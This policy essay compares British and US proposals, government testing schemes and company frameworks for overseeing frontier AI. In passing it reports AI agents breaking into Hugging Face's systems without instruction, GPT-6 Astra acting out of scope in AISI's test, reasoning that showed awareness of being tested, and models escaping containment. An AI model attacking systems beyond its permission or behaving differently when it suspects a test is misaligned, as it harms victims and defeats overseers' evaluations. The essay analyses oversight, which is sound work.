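In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed to change this. Its report, *Guardrails for Growth*, calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* sets out the ten gaps the committee found.

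Several of the gaps concern work done before release. The committee found too few controls on training, testing, internal deployment and containment. It also found that companies have no duty to complete an independently scrutinised safety assessment before deploying a high-risk system, or to report incidents and near-misses. Britain also lacks powers to gain access to models, verify developers' claims and stop unsafe work. The law does not define which harms or levels of risk are unacceptable, so a regulator with the power to stop a project would have no agreed threshold for using it.

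The remaining gaps concern irreversible model releases, liability for harm, and whistleblower protection. Irreversible release is a strong argument for acting early, because a recall may accomplish nothing once people have copied and distributed a model widely.

Developers told the committee that they would not release an unsafe model. The committee also heard that developers set different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them. They could therefore all be telling the truth and still release models that another developer would consider unsafe. Former employees described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial reasons to keep quiet.

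The committee proposes a new regulator, separate from AISI. It could require independent verification, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit a deployment, and suspend a service whose risks its provider couldn't control. Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limit ministers set. Keeping the regulator separate makes sense because companies might share less with AISI's researchers if those researchers could also shut them down.

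It would have the widest scope of any scheme discussed here, at least on paper. A British regulator could pause a training run in Britain and keep a model off the British market, but it couldn't enter a data centre in Texas. For models trained in the US, its practical power would come from requiring evidence about how the company trained the model before allowing it to serve British customers. The bigger developers might comply, or they might delay releasing their models in Britain.

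### Reactions in Britain

The committee presents safeguards as a way to encourage businesses, particularly small ones, to adopt AI, and to build an export industry in testing. Using OECD productivity estimates, it calculates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. That figure estimates the value of adopting AI and doesn't show that these rules would increase adoption, although businesses may well be more willing to buy a product that somebody else has checked.

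When the government announced much more modest plans in October, Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks praised the attention to incident reporting but warned against "heavy-handed regulation that stifles UK competitiveness", Infosecurity Magazine reported. She spoke before the committee published its report, and a power to pause training would presumably worry her more than a duty to report incidents.

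The government is taking a slower and narrower approach. Its promised amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill concern loss of control, AI-powered attacks and serious incidents. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, the Prime Minister has also proposed four international safeguards. These would keep humans in control, make developers report risks and incidents, let independent experts assess how companies manage risk, and spread the benefits of AI.

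Burnham hopes other countries will agree to the four safeguards at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. An international agreement would address the problem of geography better than a British statute could. But it is a year away even if everything goes well, and the safeguards, as reported, include no power to stop a training run.

### An unsigned American plan

A US paper from the same month, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), takes nuclear plants, dangerous pathogens and weapons as its models. It has no named author and is separate from the similarly titled plan that Senator Maria Cantwell published in October.

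Its first element is a common scale of hazards. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would set the levels and decide which safeguards each level requires. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months.

This would replace the present arrangement, in which each developer decides what counts as dangerous. A biosafety laboratory can't lower its own level because a competitor has done so. The comparison is weaker on measurement, because biologists usually know which organism is in the laboratory, whereas METR could not get a robust measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol. Agencies could publish a scale in six months but might struggle to place a particular model on it.

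Next, the government would embed its own examiners in the companies. They would have full access to facilities and models and would review safeguards during development. The paper's example is defence contractors, where Pentagon staff watch production from inside the factory. Embedded examiners could inspect a sandbox, a permission list or an alert log long before release, and the company couldn't revoke their access.

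The examiners would deal only with national security, not content moderation or business decisions. This should reassure people who fear political interference, although officials can interpret "national security" very broadly.

The paper is weaker on what happens after examiners find a problem. Its penalties take the form of civil liability and appear in a section on military and intelligence AI, where contractors would have to test systems independently and disclose known risks and serious incidents. That section points out that legal protections written for conventional weapons can shield an AI company whose model fails, even if the company should have foreseen the failure. For commercial models, the paper doesn't say what an examiner could do about an unsafe training run, and it doesn't give developers a general duty to report incidents. Examiners with full access but no power to stop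 anything would be better informed than today's evaluators but would still depend on the company's agreement.

### Objections to federal control

The paper anticipates the objection that the federal government can't or shouldn't take this on, and replies mainly that the country needs courage. That doesn't explain who the examiners would be, when qualified people are already scarce.

Others object to adding another layer of rules. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute about Cantwell's plan, Londono (2026) argues that a federal framework could help only if it replaced state laws. He considers a patchwork of rules costly and confusing. The criticism also applies to the unsigned paper, because it doesn't address what would happen to the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

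Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups took the opposite view in a letter to Senate leaders, asking for a federal minimum that states could exceed. They also wanted the government to set the standards and require independent evaluation before both internal and external deployment. Developers can reasonably complain about duplication, but the problem is small so far. New York's amendments brought its law close to California's, so a company can probably use most of the same framework for both.

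President Trump has opposed binding rules. His executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary government testing and stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The federal examiners in the unsigned paper would therefore need a new law, probably one with enough votes in Congress to override a veto.

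### How early would Congress look?

Congress has several competing proposals, which differ in scope as much as in strictness. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, is strict but narrow. It would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a model before its first release, and they would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing it. The review would last 30 days and could be extended by another 30. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

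The review would look for abilities that help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. MeriTalk's account doesn't list loss of control. Developers would hand over information about training, but only when training was largely finished. The bill could stop a dangerous product from reaching customers, but it would have done nothing about an internal research model that nobody planned to sell.

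Cantwell's plan covers more. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that NIST would write standards for risks including agents escaping secure testing environments, and that independent auditors would verify before release that developers met the standards. This would explicitly include containment in a federal rule, but an audit just before release would come too late for an agent that escaped during training.

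Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which registered outside evaluators would regularly review each large developer and its models, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

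Arbitrary action by officials is a real concern, and involving a judge protects companies from it. But the threshold is very high, and it would be hard to show in advance that a particular training run met it. The agents at Hugging Face gained broad control within hours, and few courts act that quickly.

By the end of November, Dario Amodei was asking for more than that. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that his outline for legislation included mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or deploys it internally. It also suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor, a use that involves no customers. Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, thinks slowing down is not enough. A company that expects to pass the safety checks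 may also prefer rules that burden its less prepared competitors, though that alone would not make the proposal a bad one.

### Which laws would survive?

A federal law could also shrink what the existing laws cover. The FRONTIER Act began as part of a larger draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. For three years, that draft would override state rules on how developers build models, including what they do before deployment, while leaving states free to regulate how people use AI. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that, according to Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois safety laws. Developers would still have to write risk plans, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations. Whether this would be a loss depends on the details, because one federal duty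 to undergo verification could be worth more than several state duties to publish a document.

Trahan has since been rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build new models. Obernolte, a Republican, had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

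The Democrats' victory in the November elections improves the bill's chances but does not ensure that it becomes law. They will hold 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, points out that a bill needs 60 votes to get past a Senate filibuster, and that overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks that mandatory incident reporting, whistleblower protection and kill switches might attract that much support, but that rules strong enough to slow AI development currently would not.

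## Which activities do voluntary government schemes and company frameworks cover?

While Congress debates its bills, most outside review of frontier models in the United States is voluntary for developers, as is Britain's testing. GPT-6 Astra went through both countries' reviews in 2026, and the public learned much more from Britain's. AISI published how often Astra attacked strangers' software in its test, along with reasons to be careful with the figure. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* could report little about the American review beyond Sam Altman's comment that the process was "productive".

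Officials may have found both reviews useful. A government can learn from a review even when outsiders learn nothing, so what a scheme examines should be assessed separately from what outsiders can learn from it.

### More than 40 assessments

In May 2026 the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* says this means every major US frontier developer is taking part, although Meta was not one of the five. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 assessments. It focuses mainly on hacking, biological risks and chemical weapons.

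Only some of the 40 involved unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Developers also supply versions with reduced safeguards, and the new agreements allow testing in classified settings. This access is good for measuring what a model can do, but it doesn't show how the developer trains or contains the model.

The total of 40 shows that the centre was busy, but not which models it tested, for how long, or whether a developer changed anything as a result. Brundage and colleagues did find cases where testing by CAISI and AISI led developers to fix problems before release.

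Outsiders now learn less than they used to from the U.S. centre for AI safety, since renamed CAISSI. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) says the centre had stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress began asking in August why its reports on AI systems had stopped. The centre also had no permanent leader. The White House pushed out one director after four days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre gets $10 million a year.

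Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear officials will soften findings to suit the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Either could happen, but as long as the centre publishes nothing, outsiders cannot compare its findings before and after the change.

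A recent project, DualChem, shows how much a government tester could publish safely. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes it as a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the centre, about processes that could produce either a useful material or a dangerous one. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically got about half the questions right. The best got about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use.

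Scale published the overall results but keeps the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them. Accuracy on written questions is only a rough guide to how far a novice would get in a laboratory. Still, the results give readers more specific information about how models handle risky requests than the total of 40 assessments does.

### Up to 30 days for the government

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would then decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

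The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer could ask whether a model still in development counted as covered, and could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.

The order counts the 30 days back from the date when the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", which is earlier than the release date that news reports usually cite. The government and the developer choose these partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure. The order also sets up a clearing house to find software flaws and coordinate patches. So early access is meant to give defenders time to prepare before release, as well as to let the government assess the model.

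Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still be taking part. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. A full month would be much longer than the three days Apollo had with Astra, and long enough to repeat a test after finding a mistake in it.

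The order covers only advanced cyber capabilities, not biological weapons, deception or the developer's own containment. The access period also depends on a planned release to partners, so the order would not have prompted a review of the internal OpenAI model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Stanciuc reported that talks on next steps had begun. The text was still confidential in September, and the White House doesn't appear to have published it since. According to CBS News, neither the government nor the companies have to release results or say who took part.

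Keeping the tests secret makes sense because a published hacking test could help attackers, and developers could train on it. Those reasons don't apply to the framework's rules, such as how long the government keeps a model, who sees the findings and whether officials can ask for changes. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, has asked the White House to release the framework. Until it does, a company could truthfully announce that its model had completed a government review, but customers wouldn't know what the review involved.

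### What AISI lets people see

By the Associated Press's comparison, Britain spends about eight times as much on AISI as the United States spends on its centre. AISI also examines more than the hacking ability covered by the executive order. Its supply-chain test looked at whether Astra would attack without permission, which is more useful to officials than a measure of hacking ability when they judge the risk of another incident like the one at Hugging Face.

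AISI runs these tests on its own systems, so they reveal little about a developer's containment.

AISI has published details of the router mistake in its Zero Energy network, Astra's suspicions about the supply-chain test and attacks by AISI's own agents on real people. Readers can use these details to decide how far to trust the results, which they couldn't do with a bare statement that a model passed.

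But AISI doesn't have to publish every test. If it released only the most striking results, readers would get a distorted picture of the models, and nobody outside AISI could tell. Its reports also don't generally reveal what it told a developer privately or whether the developer acted on it. AISI also needs the developer's consent to test, as the dispute over its access in September showed.

### The White House Accord

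The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document, has the widest scope of the American schemes. Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

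The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the accord's text. Under it, each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training as well as deployment, and ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team should check that these controls work and fix any problems. An independent auditor or evaluator should then assess the controls, and an independent committee of the board should receive all the reports.

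This could have helped at OpenAI in June if it had been applied properly. The internal team should have asked why responders let the run continue after the alert on the 27th, and an auditor could have asked the board the same question. But the agents attacked Hugging Face two weeks later, so the internal team would have had to act fast, and an audit the following spring would have been too late.

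The public might still have heard nothing, because the accord sends reports to the board and doesn't require companies to publish them. It also has no provision for companies to notify victims or the government after an incident. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, so six companies could hire six auditors who each define a working control differently.

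Accounts differ on what the companies promised. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, writes that they committed to embedding outside experts with the power to blow the whistle. The wording that The Western Journal quotes includes neither embedding nor whistleblowing, and would allow an auditor who visited once a year and reported only to the board.

Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* objects to the phrase "we believe each company should" because nobody can prove that a company breached a statement of belief. Its author negotiated binding agreements with companies for CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks.

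That is fair but incomplete, because the accord also states that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company that breaks its public promises. The Commission would first have to decide what "robust" controls are, because the accord doesn't define them.

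The companies have since agreed to some dates. They told officials on 3 December that by the end of the year they would form the internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for putting controls in place, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and their board committees will "aim to" meet by then to review compliance.

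These dates are an improvement, because anyone can check on 1 January whether a company has announced an auditor. Oddly, though, the auditors will be in place a month before the minimum standards are due, and a board committee could be reviewing compliance with standards that its company finished the same day. The first audits will probably show whether the companies have controls, but much less about whether those controls are good enough.

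### Promises that companies write themselves

In earlier versions of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in version 3, in force since February 2026, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Under the new version, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on the dangers it sees in its models and what it is doing about them. These reports, and METR's review of part of one, give outsiders some insight into how Anthropic judges risk, but outsiders no longer have a clear statement of what would make the company stop.

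Since then, Anthropic has halted work without the pledge, stopping its cyber evaluations in July. But pausing tests sets a company back much less than stopping a major training run while a rival catches up, which is the situation where the pledge mattered most.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into High and Critical levels and sets safeguards for each. The April 2025 version was mainly about the model. OpenAI said in August that it would rewrite the framework, and its November staged review gives much more weight to containment and monitoring.

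Astra is a public example of the framework in use. Outsiders could see that OpenAI restricted access because Astra reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. They could see much less of the internal process, including what the Safety Advisory Group recommended and whether the company's leaders accepted all of it.

The other two large developers have made narrower or more conditional promises. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind said it would review a safety case before launching a model that had reached one of its critical capability levels. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it said it would also do this before large-scale internal use. Meta's February 2025 framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and the company said it would stop developing a model whose critical risks it could not reduce. Meta's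 categories dealt with what people might do with a model, so they didn't clearly cover an agent that broke into another company without anyone's instruction.

Readers can compare these documents to see what a company has left out or changed, but the documents don't show what happened on a particular day. Someone who read OpenAI's published policies on 27 June could not have known from them that its staff were deciding whether to stop a run.

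A law can make some of these promises legally binding, as California's SB 53 does. But a company can write a modest framework for the state and keep its more ambitious promises in a separate document that it can drop without breaking the law.

### What supports each claim about GPT-6 Astra

System cards are supposed to show how a company applied its framework to a particular model. They mix several kinds of evidence, often on the same page and in the same confident tone. The table sorts some of what OpenAI reported about Astra in the system card and related statements.

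| Statement | Basis | What a reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Astra never mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden system holding a planted answer | OpenAI's own test | That Astra had not trained on similar tasks |
| Astra received 34 serious flags in replayed coding work, against 73 for Sol | OpenAI's own test | OpenAI's choice of tasks and its method of flagging |
| Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs when instructions didn't mention internet access | AISI's test | That AISI's simulation was realistic enough |
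| Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 41.1% of samples at one setting | Apollo Research's test | That the version OpenAI supplied matched the product |
| Training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions | OpenAI's description of its practice | The whole statement |
| OpenAI encrypts Astra's checkpoints and monitors all of its tool use | OpenAI's description of its practice | The whole statement, and that someone answers the alerts |

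The four statements backed by tests are all about the model. The two about the development environment, security and monitoring are backed only by OpenAI's word. They may well be true, since a company that had just suffered an embarrassing break-in had strong reason to encrypt its checkpoints. But appearing in a document full of measurements doesn't make them as well supported as AISI's result.

AISI and Apollo ran their own tests. The results make it harder for OpenAI to present a misleading picture, but they don't confirm that OpenAI ran its planted-answer test correctly.

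With little effort, OpenAI could make its cards easier to use by labelling each claim with who produced the evidence and whether anyone else had seen the underlying records. Some claims about training rest on records that no one else has seen. Apollo's four-month pilot may eventually change that, but only for cards written after it finishes.

### The case for staying voluntary

Supporters of voluntary schemes can point to their speed. US agencies produced the testing framework within 60 days of the order, while California was still settling basic questions a year after SB 53 passed. Speed matters because a new model can make last year's test useless. But the agencies' speed is less impressive because outsiders can't see whether the framework is useful.

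Voluntary schemes may also encourage developers to be candid. Developers have given CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards, and a company might be more reluctant to do so if the same officials could fine it. AISI's relationship with developers probably also depends on its having no power to fine them. However, a government can have both a voluntary testing body and a regulator, as in the British committee's plan to separate AISI from a new regulator. Candour towards officials also doesn't help the public unless some of the information is made public.

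Classified expertise is a stronger argument, at least for hacking and weapons. The NSA knows things about real attacks and defences that Apollo or METR can't, and a company might not want to know them. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones, meaning they learn the test instead of the skill. This argument doesn't apply to incident disclosure or simple containment checks.

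The Cato Institute argues for adaptable rules. It likes that the accord lets companies choose their own auditors, because a government licensing scheme could become slow and prescriptive. It also argues that audit records would help courts tell recklessness from an honest accident. That seems right, provided that the auditors write down what they find. But adaptable rules can also be weakened quickly. Anthropic, for example, dropped its pause pledge without needing anyone outside the company to agree.

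The objections are mostly about the absence of duties. Developers don't have to take part, which matters more for companies that weren't part of the discussions. Cato itself asks what would happen if a new frontier company declined to follow the accord. The safest developers may also be the most willing to invite reviewers, in which case the companies that most need review would receive the least.

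Nobody has to act on the findings, either. Under the executive order, a company could release a model even if the NSA found it alarming. The company would face pressure if the public knew about the warning, but under a confidential scheme the public might never find out.

Earlier pledges are another reason for doubt. Sanger points out that President Biden obtained similar ones in 2023, yet the companies' own accounts show that their early-warning systems failed in 2026. Most of the incidents came to light afterwards. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledges, told Sanger that the drafters knew voluntary promises would not be enough, and that Biden followed the pledges with an executive order, which Trump later overrode.

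Sanger also notes that drug companies don't approve their own drugs and that AI companies need more government approvals for a data centre than for the model inside it. The drug comparison supports a duty to submit evidence better than it supports a licence, because drug regulators know roughly what a convincing trial looks like, while AISI has judged the science too immature to certify an AI system as safe.

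A voluntary scheme can also leave companies open to undefined penalties. Cato complains that the accord does not limit what the government may do to a company that falls short, and suggests that officials could respond with export controls or lawsuits as they pleased. A law with defined duties and penalties would restrain companies, but it would also protect them from this discretion.

More information about testing could be made public without a new law. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) asks for "verifiable evidence" in place of "institutional faith". For a government test, useful evidence would include the name and version of the model, the length of the test, the risks it covered, and whether officials raised concerns that the developer had not resolved. This would let outsiders distinguish a month of hard testing from an afternoon's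 demonstration, and notice when a major developer had not taken part, without revealing test questions or helping attackers.

### The arrangements side by side

The table uses the same five objects as the table of laws. "Tested" means that the scheme's evaluators examine the object directly, "promised" means that companies have committed to address it, and "absent" means that the published arrangement has no specific provision for it. The verdicts are the author's, and those for the US testing framework rely on the executive order because the framework is confidential.

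OpenAI's row includes its staged review and its targets for disclosing incidents. Google DeepMind and Meta have no rows because five separate verdicts on their 2025 texts could easily be out of date. The October guidance from three US agencies also has no row, although its voluntary practices on containment and incident reporting are more detailed than the accord's.

| Arrangement | The model | Development environment | Containment | Monitoring | Incident disclosure | What the public gets |
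|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI's agreements | Tested | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Names of the companies, broad subjects and a total; very little research since it stopped publishing |
| US testing framework under the June order | Tested, for hacking ability | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | The order, but not the framework; no duty to publish results or participants |
| White House Accord | Promised | Promised | Promised | Promised | Absent | The text and some deadlines; no duty to publish audits |
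| AISI's voluntary testing | Tested | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Selected results with methods and caveats |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Promised | Promised | Depends on the Risk Report | Depends on the Risk Report | Depends on the Risk Report | The policy and Risk Reports, with some evidence withheld |
| OpenAI's frameworks | Promised | Promised | Promised | Promised | Promised | Policies and system cards, with little proof that staff followed the policies |
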